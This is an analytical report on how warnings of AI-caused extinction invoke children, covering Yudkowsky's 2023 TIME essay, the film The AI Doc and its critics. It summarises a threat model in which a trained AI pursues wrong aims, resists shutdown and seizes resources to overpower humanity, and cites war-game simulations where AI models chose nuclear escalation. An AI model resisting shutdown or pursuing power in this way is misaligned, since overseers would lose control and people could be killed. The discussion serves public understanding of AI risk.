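# Appeals to children and parental love in warnings of human extinction from AI

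## What the appeal says and how it can be judged

Some people who warn that artificial intelligence could end humanity say that children alive today may die before adulthood because of AI. In this report, "the childhood claim" refers to that warning. Since 2023, parents, researchers and campaigners have made it in essays, films, protests and meetings with lawmakers, usually to support a call to stop or slow work on the most capable systems. Whether the claim is fair depends on several questions that it combines, starting with why anyone expects AI to kill people at all.

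### Why some researchers expect extinction

The worry is about superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the case for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, and Soares is its president.

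Their argument starts from how engineers make a modern AI system. They store billions of numbers and let an automatic procedure adjust them slightly after each answer until the answers come out well, rather than writing the system line by line. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) likens this to growing a plant without knowing much about DNA. Another comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who found energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener that contains no energy. Likewise, training a system to give helpful answers might produce one whose aims match helpfulness only during training.

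Odd aims alone wouldn't kill anyone, so MIRI's *The Problem* next argues that a system good at long and difficult tasks will work around whatever obstructs its aim, as a chess program does. Being shut down would obstruct nearly any aim, and having more energy, material and control would help with it. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would therefore compete with humans for things they need to live, and it would win, because it could think far faster and invent technology they had no defence against. It could do this without hating anyone, just as people who clear forests for land bear orangutans no ill will. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in aggressively and soon.

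Others think the argument fails, or at least hasn't been established. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that engineers, unlike evolution, can pause, run tests and change course, so safe aims may be easier to instil than the book allows. A hostile system, however intelligent, might still fail against good security, human resistance and other AI systems. Before the first superhuman system arrived, visible accidents could bring regulation, and each generation of AI could help researchers make the next one safer. Kraus doesn't dismiss the danger, and thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

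Some critics object to the subject of extinction from AI itself. Timnit Gebru questioned in June 2023 how much serious attention such worries deserve, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) recounts, and others call them a diversion from nearer harms such as lost jobs and misinformation. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 100 experts judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that the AI systems of the time could not yet permanently escape human control but were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Rose Hadshar's conclusion, from a 2023 review of the evidence, that it is hard to be extremely confident either that AI with the wrong aims poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

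People in this debate often summarize their view as a p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers who answered a question of this kind in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question specified no date, and it also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, in which people might survive with no say over their own fate. Both features make it hard to turn a p(doom) into a statement about a particular child.

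### Four statements in one sentence

Suppose a father says at a public meeting, "My daughter is four, and if we don't stop the companies racing to build superintelligence, she won't live to start secondary school. Nobody ever asked her." He has made a forecast (AI will cause human extinction within about seven years), a deduction (his daughter will be alive then, so she will die in it), a moral point (she did not choose the risk) and a demand (stop the companies). A listener can accept some of these and reject others, because they rest on different kinds of support.

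The forecast needs evidence about how soon superintelligence could arrive, how likely it is to have dangerous aims, and whether it could overpower everyone. The girl's age and her father's love are not evidence on any of these questions. The father's figure of seven years also needs separate support, because it does not follow from MIRI's 90% estimate, even if a listener accepts that estimate in full. MIRI's researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two of writing, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away, by which time a baby born that day would be an adult.

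If humanity goes extinct, the daughter dies by definition. But the conclusion that she will die can't be more certain than the forecast of extinction. If the father privately puts the chance of extinction within seven years at 10%, he has grounds for saying that his daughter has a one in ten chance of dying this way, but not for saying "she won't live". The deduction also fails for any catastrophe that leaves people alive. It applies equally to the father, his listeners and the head of the AI company. The girl's age adds a deadline to the sentence, but it doesn't make her more likely to die this way than the adults.

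The moral point is factually correct, since a four-year-old has agreed to nothing, but the principle behind it needs argument. That principle is roughly that it is wrong to put a person in danger of death for other people's gain when she has had no say. It doesn't depend on the seven-year timescale or on certainty. Imposing even a one per cent risk on her might be wrong, so this part of the sentence holds up best if the forecast turns out to be too confident. However, parents and governments regularly take risks on children's behalf, including every car journey, so the principle has to specify how large a risk is too large, and for what benefit. Most adults didn't choose this risk either. A halt to AI could also harm the girl without her consent if it delayed a medicine she will one day need.

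To judge the father's demand, a listener needs evidence about whether a halt would work, whether countries could hold one another to it, and whether something less drastic would be enough. MIRI wants a worldwide ban, and holds that rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one form the necessary pact could take. A listener could fully accept the father's forecast and still oppose his demand if she thought that stopping the companies in her own country would hand the work to less careful ones elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a more general difficulty, which it calls the evidence dilemma. Governments may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act too early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

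Conversely, a person can want action without sharing the father's forecast. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no date or probability and does not mention children.

### Whose child

The father's statement about his own daughter is testimony. It shows that he believes, or at least says he believes, the forecast firmly enough to apply it to her, but it isn't evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. Testimony is awkward to answer because a listener who disputes his seven-year forecast can sound as if she is dismissing his fear for his daughter, which is real whatever the date.

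Now suppose he turns to a woman in the front row and says, "Your son won't live to start secondary school." The appeal is now about the listener's child instead of his own. The underlying forecast is the same, and if it is true, it applies to her son as much as to his daughter, so she may well want to know. But he is no longer reporting on himself. He is asking her to picture her son's death, and any answer she gives will be about her son.

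A poster that reads "Children alive today may never grow up" refers to children in general. People can dispute it without discussing their own families, and readers can compare it with estimates for a whole population. Its weakness is vagueness about which children would die, how many, and by when. Speakers also shift between forms, and a speech that opens with "my daughter" can easily end with "your children too". Such shifts change how hard it is to disagree with the forecast without changing its accuracy.

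### Persuasion, manipulation and fear

Persuasion is changing someone's mind by giving reasons or evidence that they can weigh. For example, a doctor tells a patient what smoking does to the lungs and how likely he is to die early if he continues or if he quits. She adds that his children are six and nine, and that he has often said he wants to see them grown up. Mentioning the children is appropriate because it connects the odds to something he already cares about, and he can still understand her and decide to keep smoking.

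Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or misdirecting a person's judgment. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, distinguishes it from rational persuasion and coercion. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they emphasize bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. A doctor manipulates a patient who smokes if she tells him he will be dead within a year, knowing that his risk is far lower. On the pressure account, she also manipulates him if she leaves out the odds and says that a father who loved his children would have quit by now. That remark tells him nothing about his lungs, but it makes refusing shameful, and he may quit just to escape the shame.

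A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to get people to act against it. One example is the photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. The term covers both honest and dishonest messages, so a fear appeal may be persuasion or manipulation, depending on how it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking as not obviously manipulative, even when the viewer learns nothing new from them. But its list of tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation includes focusing a person's attention on something she fears and increasing the fear until she changes her mind.

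Whether fear appeals work is a separate question. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) describes proponents who are confident that they work and opponents who are just as confident that they backfire. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) gives one reason why both sides can find support. Strong fear seems to change behaviour most when the audience also hears of something effective it can do, but fear can also lead people to avoid the subject or resist the message. A smoker warned by a doctor can throw the packet away, but a mother who has just heard that her son will die unless every AI company in the world stops has nothing so simple to do. A warning of this kind may therefore be more likely than the doctor's to end in avoidance.

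### Three questions

Anyone who meets the childhood claim, in whatever form, can ask three things about it.

One test of the appeal is whether its claim is accurate as worded. "She won't live to start secondary school" expresses near certainty and sets a date, so the speaker needs support for both, and it is fair to compare the sentence with the speaker's own p(doom). "She may not grow up" is much easier to defend, but it is true at any probability above zero and tells a listener little without a number. The father at the meeting may sincerely believe what he says and still be wrong.

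One way to test whether the mention of children adds a reason or only pressure is to remove it. The father's sentence then becomes "If we don't stop the companies racing to build superintelligence, everyone will be dead within seven years." The forecast and the demand are intact, but two reasons are affected. The point about consent is gone, or at least weakened, and so is the reminder that parents owe their own children a protection they don't owe to strangers. Removing the children also removes some pressure, namely the discomfort of contradicting a frightened father in public. A single mention of a child can add both reasons and pressure, so the question will often be how much of each it adds.

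A listener who loves their children should be able to reject the appeal without the speaker treating the answer as a failure of love. They might reply, "I love my son, and I think your forecast is wrong", or "I love my son, and I think a halt would leave him worse off". Some evidence suggests that such replies describe the real disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, and looked for the points at which optimists and pessimists about extinction first disagree. About 40% of those points concerned causes, 26% forecasts and only 11% values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of parents, and people often leave their values unspoken, although the method tries to recover unspoken premises too.

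One pair that Koçak and colleagues compared was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who expects capabilities to arrive gradually and safety measures to keep up, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capabilities will advance and whether people could recover from a failure, and love for other people can't settle either question. Koçak and colleagues warn that such disputes, which new evidence could still narrow, may harden into conflicts over identity and values. Telling parents that rejecting the appeal means they don't care enough about their children makes this more likely.

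## Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in TIME and the lost tooth

In March 2023 Elon Musk and hundreds of others signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky thought the letter understated the danger and wrote an essay for TIME calling for an indefinite halt. He recalled in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that the magazine gave him one day to write it. The essay mentions children in four places, each for a different purpose.

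### What Yudkowsky demanded

He wrote that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes him as saying that he meant this not as a remote chance but as "the obvious thing that would happen". He argued that a six-month pause would not help. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and making superhuman AI safe, even in the minimal sense that it would not kill everybody, could take at least half as long. They also could not learn from a failure, as engineers usually do, because nobody would survive it.

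He therefore asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the large clusters of specialized chips used to train AI and track every such chip sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Nuclear powers in the alliance should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary.

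### Nina

Yudkowsky's essay quotes a message his partner sent him when a girl named Nina lost a tooth. He wrote that once "the insider conversation" was about the grief of watching your daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that "she's not going to get a chance to grow up", it was too late to play political chess over a six-month moratorium. His wording implies that Nina is his partner's daughter, but he doesn't say in either passage about her whether he is her father.

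The mother's message is hard to fault as the report of a feeling. She was writing to her partner and had no audience to win over, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a speech would be. Its later publication doesn't change why she wrote it.

The grief includes a forecast that Nina will not grow up, which implies a deadline. Children usually lose their first tooth at about six, so a girl who lost hers in 2023 would turn eighteen in about 2035. That deadline is looser than the one in the film *The AI Doc*, which mentions high school, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't support it either. His thirty years is a guess at how long safety work could take, not at when superintelligence will arrive. His argument would be just as good if it arrived in 2028 or in 2045, when Nina would already be an adult.

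Yudkowsky also used the grief as evidence of what insiders believe. Without the child, the sentence would read roughly, "When the people closest to this work privately expect everyone to die, six months isn't worth arguing about." That may be a good reason for a reader who can't judge the technical case, since what experts admit in private can be more informative than what they announce. The story of the girl's tooth makes the belief vivid and shows that somebody really holds it, but the strength of the argument depends on how many insiders do, which one anecdote can't establish.

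Yudkowsky mentions Nina again after the list of demands. If policy changed on that scale, he wrote, he and his partner would hold each other and say that a miracle had happened, and that there was now a chance that "maybe Nina will live". He hedged the good outcome twice and treated the bad one as the default. This is consistent with a 2023 profile in TIME, which reported that on 1 April 2022 he put humanity's chance of survival at 0%, and that this was not an April Fools' joke. A MIRI spokesperson told the magazine that it does not add to its employees' retirement savings because it expects AI to disrupt the future too much, for worse or for better, for ordinary retirement planning to make sense.

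The line about Nina is an honest account of how likely Yudkowsky thinks extinction is, and it helps his argument by showing how much policy would be enough to give him any hope. He could have made the same point by writing "Then I would think we had a chance." Because the sentence names a girl, readers who oppose the moratorium may feel that they are taking away her chance, although they may simply think that the moratorium would fail or that she was never in that much danger.

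### The policymakers' children and the innocent

In the third passage, Yudkowsky turned from his own household to policymakers' families. He wrote that such a large demand can succeed only if policymakers realize that carrying on as usual and doing what is politically easy means "their own kids are going to die too".

Yudkowsky gave no age here, and a senator's kids may be forty, so strictly this is only a consequence of the forecast that everyone dies, not the childhood claim. The policymaker would die too, but Yudkowsky may have mentioned the children instead because they add a real reason for concern. A seventy-five-year-old politician might lose ten or fifteen years of life to a catastrophe, while her grandchildren would lose nearly all of theirs, and she may well care more about that.

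This passage leaves the least room to disagree. People can only "realize" what is true, so the wording implies that a policymaker who rejects the forecast hasn't yet noticed a fact. It also suggests that her motive is to do what is politically easy. It doesn't allow for a policymaker who has read the arguments and puts the risk at 2%, or who thinks that airstrikes on other countries' data centres would start a war. The passage resembles the doctor's remark that a father who loved his children would have quit smoking by now, but it is milder because Yudkowsky didn't accuse anyone of not loving their children.

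Yudkowsky ended with a warning that carrying on would kill everybody, including children who "did not choose this and did not do anything wrong". Because the sentence is about children in general, it is easier to dispute than the line about policymakers' kids. Nobody disputes that children are innocent, but Yudkowsky tied that point to a forecast he stated as certain, which limits the number of readers it can persuade. A reader who puts the risk at 5% may decide that the whole sentence is meant for somebody else, although the point about consent could move her too. She would have had to accept much less if he had written, "We are taking a one in twenty chance with the lives of children who never agreed to it."

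### "The insider conversation"

Yudkowsky founded the online forum LessWrong in 2009, and its readers are about as friendly an audience as he could have found. Even so, a commenter there who works full-time on the dangers of advanced AI objected to two of the four passages.

The first complaint was about the closing line. The commenter wrote that no existing argument was rigorous enough to justify saying, without any uncertainty, that everyone will die. The complaint is mostly right. Earlier in the essay, Yudkowsky called extinction the "most likely result", which leaves a little room for survival, but he then called it "the obvious thing that would happen", which removes much of that room. The last lines have no qualifier except "if we go ahead".

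The second complaint was about the tooth. The commenter objected to Yudkowsky calling this "the" insider conversation, when it was between one insider and his partner. That insider, the commenter said, was at the absolute extreme of expert opinion, especially among people who had done active research in the previous few years, and a typical reader could easily come away thinking otherwise. The commenter didn't question the mother's grief, which shows that a reader can accept a parent's testimony and still dispute what it is supposed to prove.

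Another user defended the essay, partly by asking whether the commenter would also demand a statement of uncertainty from technology companies and politicians, who talk about building AI as capable as people in ways that assume everyone will still be alive afterwards. The commenter said yes, at least from anyone who professes certainty that there is nothing to worry about. The defender replied that the true opposite of Yudkowsky's claim was the much more modest "it's not the case that we all die", but then agreed that Yudkowsky should have added some uncertainty.

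The defender thought the passage about the tooth should be judged mainly by whether it left the public closer to the truth. Most people had no idea that experts took extinction seriously. The defender guessed that a majority of the people building advanced AI, weighted by how much they contributed, thought it a serious possibility, meaning perhaps 5% or more. The defender had also felt exactly the same way about their own daughter for about two years, since coming to expect advanced AI sooner.

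That makes two households, which is a fair answer to anyone who thought the reaction to the tooth was peculiar to one family. It doesn't justify the phrase "the insider conversation". If most insiders put the risk at 5% or somewhat above, then most of them expect their daughters to grow up. That guess is much closer to the median of 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey than to the view of a mother who thinks her child won't. A reader who had never heard of the danger may have come away with a more accurate idea of whether experts worry but a less accurate idea of how much.

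A different defence appealed to precaution. Someone who thinks there may be a lion in a bush tells the tribe to back away and leaves the nuanced discussion for later. Others answered that avoiding extinction takes more than a reflex, and that the bush may hold things the tribe needs while the chance of a lion is low. The analogy works when backing away sacrifices almost nothing, but Yudkowsky was asking for airstrikes on other countries' data centres and a tolerance for nuclear risk. With stakes and proposals like these, the first commenter seems right that a writer has to be clear about how confident he is.

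Readers' views of the policy depended on how likely they thought ruin was. In another discussion on the forum, a reader who put the risk at about 1% wrote that Yudkowsky's proposals would be deranged at that level and compelling at 50%. Someone answered that even 1% of eight billion people is eighty million, enough to justify decades of safety research. A third participant argued that if only very advanced AI could cure ageing, a thirty-year halt would lead to at least 1.9 billion deaths. The figure rests on a large assumption, but the argument makes the same kind of appeal against a halt, on behalf of the old instead of the young.

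### Why he wrote so plainly

Little of the public argument over the essay concerned the children. The loudest critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence because of the sentence about airstrikes, and he addressed that charge when he explained his style.

Yudkowsky answered his critics on Twitter soon afterwards, and *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* (2023) collects his replies. He wrote that he had learned from George Orwell and Robert Heinlein to admit that politics rests on force. People who break a law go to jail, and a treaty that works may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. In his view, a writer who hides this behind soft words gets support for a policy without having to justify the harm it may do. He had stated the harm openly so that honest opponents could argue that it was too great. He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. "I expect that we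 all die," he wrote, but he thought a coalition of nuclear powers could do something this extraordinary if enough people decided that they didn't want to die.

His second reason, given in the same replies, was that countries must know in advance exactly what will trigger an attack, and that both world wars started because they didn't. He returned to the point in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, citing a view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite warnings for conciliation.

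These are good reasons for writing "airstrike". They also give a standard for judging the passages about children, which Yudkowsky did not defend separately. An honest opponent who wants to argue that the sacrifice is too great needs to know the size of the danger as well as the sacrifice required to avoid it. Yudkowsky was frank about the sacrifice and about his own expectation, but he did not tell readers how unusual that expectation was, and the phrase "the insider conversation" suggested that it was common.

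His frankness about force also complicates the essay's last line. Sanctions that starve families starve children, and a nuclear exchange would too. Those children would not have chosen the moratorium or done anything wrong either. Yudkowsky could reply that a small chance of a war which some people survive is better than near-certain extinction. That is a strong reply if his forecast is right, but the argument then depends on the forecast, because the innocence of children is a reason both for and against using force.

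### Laughter at the White House

The essay came up at a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023. Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the signatories of the open letter wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, pointed to principles the administration had published in October 2022 and to a "comprehensive process" already under way. Doocy then said that an expert from MIRI expected "literally everyone on Earth" to die without an indefinite pause, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good.

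The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter in the room and from Jean-Pierre, who remarked on Doocy's delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She repeated that there was a comprehensive process, later said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and thanked him for the drama. The next reporter, who wanted to ask about an American journalist detained in Russia, apologized for turning to "a little more serious topic".

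Doocy had quoted the forecast without mentioning Nina, the policymakers' kids or the innocent children. Perhaps nobody would have laughed at a question about a six-year-old's tooth, though the joke was partly about Doocy's manner, and such a question would not have given Jean-Pierre any more evidence.

Children came up elsewhere in the same briefing, when Jean-Pierre pressed Congress to ban assault weapons after a recent shooting in Nashville and spoke of "our kids being killed". Nobody laughed or called this manipulative. Appeals to children are ordinary in politics, and hers had the advantage of referring to deaths that had already happened. People could argue about whether a ban would work without first having to accept a forecast.

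One sympathetic reader showed the essay to four friends who had nothing to do with AI. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought that if experts believed it possible, it made sense to slow down drastically. Another already found the combination of power, speed and poor understanding alarming and wanted safeguards, but thought the essay overwrought and missed some links in its argument. Both wanted something done without sharing Yudkowsky's certainty. A reader who already feared AI called the piece "very hard hitting and emotional" and reported breaking down in tears. These anecdotes come from people well disposed to the cause, and it's impossible to tell from them how much of the effect came from the children and how much from being told that everyone will die.

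### Children in his later writing

Yudkowsky repeated the unqualified forecast in the title of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like the last lines of the TIME essay, the title states a condition and then a certain outcome.

Children are less prominent in Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He imagines the United States and China warning North Korea to shut down a secret data centre "out of terror for our lives and the lives of our children". Near the end he writes that people need such a ban for their own survival and for that of "our children, or our pets, or our garden plants". He gives no child a name, an age or a deadline in these lines. Removing the children would leave the argument unchanged and hardly reduce the pressure on the reader. He also grants in passing that people disagree about the rough probability of extinction, which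 he did not do in the final lines of the 2023 essay.

Somebody had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and some opponents of regulation were arguing that anyone who truly believed in extinction would have to resort to violence. Yudkowsky responded in the essay by asking how certain a hypothetical parent must be that her child has terminal cancer before she starts killing puppies. He answered that it doesn't matter whether she is 10% or 99.9% sure, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. Similarly, he argued, if someone attacked one executive or company, every other company would keep working, and the public would turn against the cause.

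One reader thought Yudkowsky had picked the wrong comparison. The attacker presumably saw Altman as part of the cause of the danger, so he was less like a parent who kills puppies than one who kills smokers to keep his daughter's cancer from coming back. That is probably closer to how such a person thinks, but Yudkowsky's reply would be the same, since killing some smokers wouldn't cure the girl either.

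Here he used parental love very differently than he had in 2023. He assumed the parent was desperate and asked whether what she was about to do would help. The same question applies to his moratorium, even for a mother who fully accepts his forecast.

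## The AI Doc and the children not expected to reach high school

Unlike Yudkowsky, who had made up his mind when he wrote his TIME essay, the film-maker Daniel Roher was new to the subject of AI's dangers and about to become a father when he took it up. Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* with Charlie Tyrell. It opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. In it Tristan Harris, a campaigner for AI regulation, tells Roher about parents who think their children won't live to reach high school. Interviewers and reviewers have since repeated Harris's remark in stronger terms.

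### Roher's question

Ted Tremper, one of the producers, outlined the plot in Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, a podcast episode that Harris co-hosted. Roher first asks experts how AI works and how it might go wrong, and hears that it could cause human extinction. He tells his wife, who is now pregnant, and she tells him to find hope. He then meets people who are excited about AI, can't reconcile their views with the first group's, and turns to the people running the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed to talk to him, but according to Tremper they didn't reassure him. The last part suggests ways for viewers to get involved.

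Daniel Kwan, another producer, said the team needed a single story because AI, unlike nuclear war, has no one worst case that a director can film. Both directors were expecting their first children, and Kwan saw a beautiful parallel with humanity giving birth to something new and unknown. The parallel is loose, since expectant parents know roughly what a baby will become, while the experts in the film disagree about what AI will become.

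The pregnancy has a more useful role in the plot. Common Sense Media's review of *The AI Doc*, written for parents, describes it as the turning point. Roher has heard the predictions of extinction, learns that his wife is pregnant, and only then looks for experts who disagree. Every mention of a child in the TIME essay supported the warning, whereas here becoming a father gives Roher a reason to check the warning before he accepts it.

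He also asks his interviewees whether they have children or want any. Steve Inskeep played some of their answers in NPR's *Expert talks about the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence*. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, would rather get through "this critical period" first. Yudkowsky said that he had no children but would want a family "in some other world than this world", which suggests that he isn't Nina's father. According to Upworthy's *'The AI Doc' documentary on Netflix is horrifying, hopeful, and beautifully human*, the optimists answered with a firm yes and said there had never been a better time to be born.

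Someone who gives up having children because of a forecast probably believes it, since the decision is a large sacrifice. But the optimists may be just as sincere, so a viewer who treats sincerity as evidence may find it on both sides. The question of having children is also a poor measure of risk. A woman who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still have a baby because a 90% chance of an ordinary life seems well worth having, while a man who puts it at 1% may not want children anyway. Roher was also no longer deciding whether to have a child, only how worried to be and what to do about it.

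The companies that sold the film mentioned the father-to-be but not the fear that children won't reach high school. Focus Features, its American distributor, described a man trying to understand the world "his child is about to inherit". Netflix's page for *The AI Doc* says the film investigates how AI could affect "his child's life". Both descriptions assume that the child will grow up, which the parents in Harris's sentence doubt.

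### "I know people"

Harris, who used to work at Google, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on technology companies. He helped start *The AI Doc* but didn't produce it. Soon after ChatGPT came out, he and his colleague Aza Raskin asked Kwan and the producer Jonathan Wang how much they knew about AI, and the conversations that followed led to the film.

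Harris tells Roher that he knows people working on AI risk "who don't expect their children to make it to high school". The fullest version of this sentence in print is in a commentary by Sasha Costanza-Chock, a design scholar at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. CalMatters published the commentary, and the Almanac, a local paper in California, reprinted it.

Harris's claim is easy to believe as a statement about his acquaintances, since it is true if he knows two such people. Nina's mother had the same thought in 2023, and so did the LessWrong user who defended the passage about her. Many people who work on AI risk chose the field because they were already worried, so it would be surprising if Harris had met nobody who felt this way.

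It is much harder to know what to conclude from it. Harris doesn't name the parents or say how many there are, so a viewer can't ask them what they think will happen or check that he has reported them correctly. Readers of the TIME essay at least knew whose daughter had lost the tooth and who was grieving. If Harris knew two hundred people in the field and five had said this to him, his sentence would still be true even if the other 195 all expected their children to graduate.

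Parents who don't expect their child to reach high school presumably think the child is more likely than not to die first, which is far more pessimistic than the typical answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The timing of the forecast is unclear because Harris doesn't give the children's ages. Americans start high school at about fourteen, so the parents of a newborn would be predicting a catastrophe within about fourteen years, and the parents of a twelve-year-old within about two.

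Inskeep, interviewing Harris when the film was new, reminded him that he quotes "AI researchers or scientists" who say this about their kids. That group differs from "people who work on AI risk," which could include lawyers and campaigners and leaves out the many researchers who build AI without studying its dangers. Inskeep's listeners could reasonably think that this pessimism was common throughout the profession.

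By June, Yung-Coak (2026) had reviewed the film in *Are you an apocalyptist or an optimist?* for Harbingers' Magazine, which teenagers write and edit. She was born in 2009 and is about high-school age herself. She reported that some of the pessimists whom Roher interviews say their own children "won't survive to make it to high school". She probably had Harris's line in mind, but Harris was reporting what other people believe, and he said "don't expect" rather than "won't". The only pessimist she names is Yudkowsky, who tells Roher that he has no children.

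Inskeep and Yung-Coak may not have meant to exaggerate. Inskeep was summarizing for radio, and Yung-Coak was compressing a 104-minute film into a short review. But both changes made the claim sound better supported than it was. The words that limit it, "I know people who work on AI risk", are duller and easier to forget than the mention of children, so a speaker who phrases the claim this way can expect the audience to forget the limits.

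### Harris's answer on NPR

When Inskeep brought up the sentence in its new wording, Harris said "Yeah" without restoring the limits, and went on to say that AI carries a great deal of risk. As an example, he described a recent university study in which a researcher had put the leading AI models through simulated wars. Harris said the models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. He took this to show that AI reasons in ways people don't understand and that "we don't control what it's going to do".

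If Harris described the study correctly, it is a reason to keep these systems away from nuclear weapons, but it gives little support to the sentence Inskeep had asked about. To get from the war games to a child's death before high school, a listener has to assume that governments will let such systems launch weapons, or that commanders will follow their advice. The systems would also have to behave in a real war as they do in a game, and all this would have to happen within a few years. The study also isn't evidence of what the parents fear, and Harris didn't say whether it was nuclear escalation or, as with MIRI, a superintelligence with the wrong aims.

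Inskeep never asked Harris for names or numbers and soon moved on, and Harris may have promised to keep these conversations private. But he could have said how many people he meant, and whether most of their colleagues agreed with them, without identifying anyone. He relied on unnamed insiders elsewhere too. In Talk Easy's *Tristan Harris*, a podcast episode about the film, he said he had received calls from people inside AI companies, and compared these calls to one from Robert Oppenheimer before the atomic bomb.

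Most of what Harris told Inskeep had nothing to do with extinction. He argued that AI companies can justify their spending only by replacing human workers, which would send the money that now goes to wages to five or ten firms. A government funded by taxes on those firms would then have less reason to spend on health care or child care, or to listen to voters. A parent who thinks the high-school forecast is absurd could accept all of this. When Harris added that he wasn't "saying this to scare people", he was talking about the economics, and it would be harder to say the same of the line about the children.

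He also has a better argument for taking extinction seriously. On the podcast with the producers, he pointed out that new cancer drugs don't prevent an attack with biological weapons, but such an attack could leave a world unable to benefit from the drugs. The worst harms can therefore cancel the benefits, although some benefits would also reduce the danger, since an AI that speeds up vaccine design would give some protection against a biological weapon. Still, the argument gives people a reason to care about a small risk, and they can examine that reason without knowing what anybody's friends privately expect.

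### Feeling it together

The film's makers defend appealing to emotion as a way to solve a coordination problem. Harris described someone who is worried about AI but whose family only wants to talk about how useful it is for writing code. Such people may be common, but each feels alone. In his view, a film that everybody has seen creates common knowledge, meaning that each person knows something and knows that the others know it too. This matters for politics because a mother who is worried about AI may not go to a town meeting by herself, but might if she knew that half the street was worried too.

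Describing the same aim, Raskin said that changing course would require clarity "where all mammals feel the same thing at the same time". He and Harris had long wanted an AI equivalent of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. At the Sundance festival, where *The AI Doc* premiered in January 2026, Raskin saw people laugh, gasp and sob. He said the screening recommitted him to the cause because, even after years of work on the subject, part of him still hid from the problem.

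His experience supports the makers up to a point. People often fail to act on what they already believe, like the smoker who knows the odds, and a strong feeling can bring their behaviour into line with their beliefs. But Raskin held his beliefs before he saw the film. A woman who first hears of extinction while sitting next to a weeping stranger learns that the stranger is frightened, but she may leave thinking she has learned that extinction is likely. Shared feeling differs from common knowledge, which has to be true, because an audience can dread a forecast whether or not it is right.

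Kwan argued for seeing the film with others by describing a journalist who had watched it alone, kept saying "It's over, man", and wished there had been someone to talk to afterwards. Kwan urged him to trust the process. He believes that viewers go through a kind of grief for the future they had expected, and that it's easier in a crowd. He may be right, but the journalist's first reaction sounds more like resignation than a wish to act. The film's closing suggestions are meant to prevent resignation, but they didn't satisfy Yung-Coak. She gave the film four stars out of five, withholding the fifth because it offered no overall solution, and said she knew more but was just as anxious as before.

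The filmmakers say they don't want to tell people what to think. Wang likes Tremper's description of the film as a first date, after which nobody has to get married. Raskin believes optimists and pessimists will each find their own view put strongly. Kwan hopes viewers leave certain only that "the default path we're on is not the one we want". This leaves plenty of room to disagree about extinction, more than Yudkowsky left in 2023. It leaves less room to conclude, after listening to everyone, that the companies are going at about the right speed. The film is even-handed about how bad things might get but argues for changing course, as a documentary is entitled to do.

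### Children already killed

Reviewers mostly liked having a nervous father as their guide. The Upworthy writer, who normally scrolls past technology documentaries, was riveted, and remarked that parents have asked Roher's question wherever there was war or hunger. Common Sense Media found the film skilfully made, but "more of a personal essay than a definitive look" at AI, and noted that Roher struggles to reach a conclusion. Roher made the subject approachable by presenting it through his own worry, which also let him end the film without saying how likely the worst outcome is.

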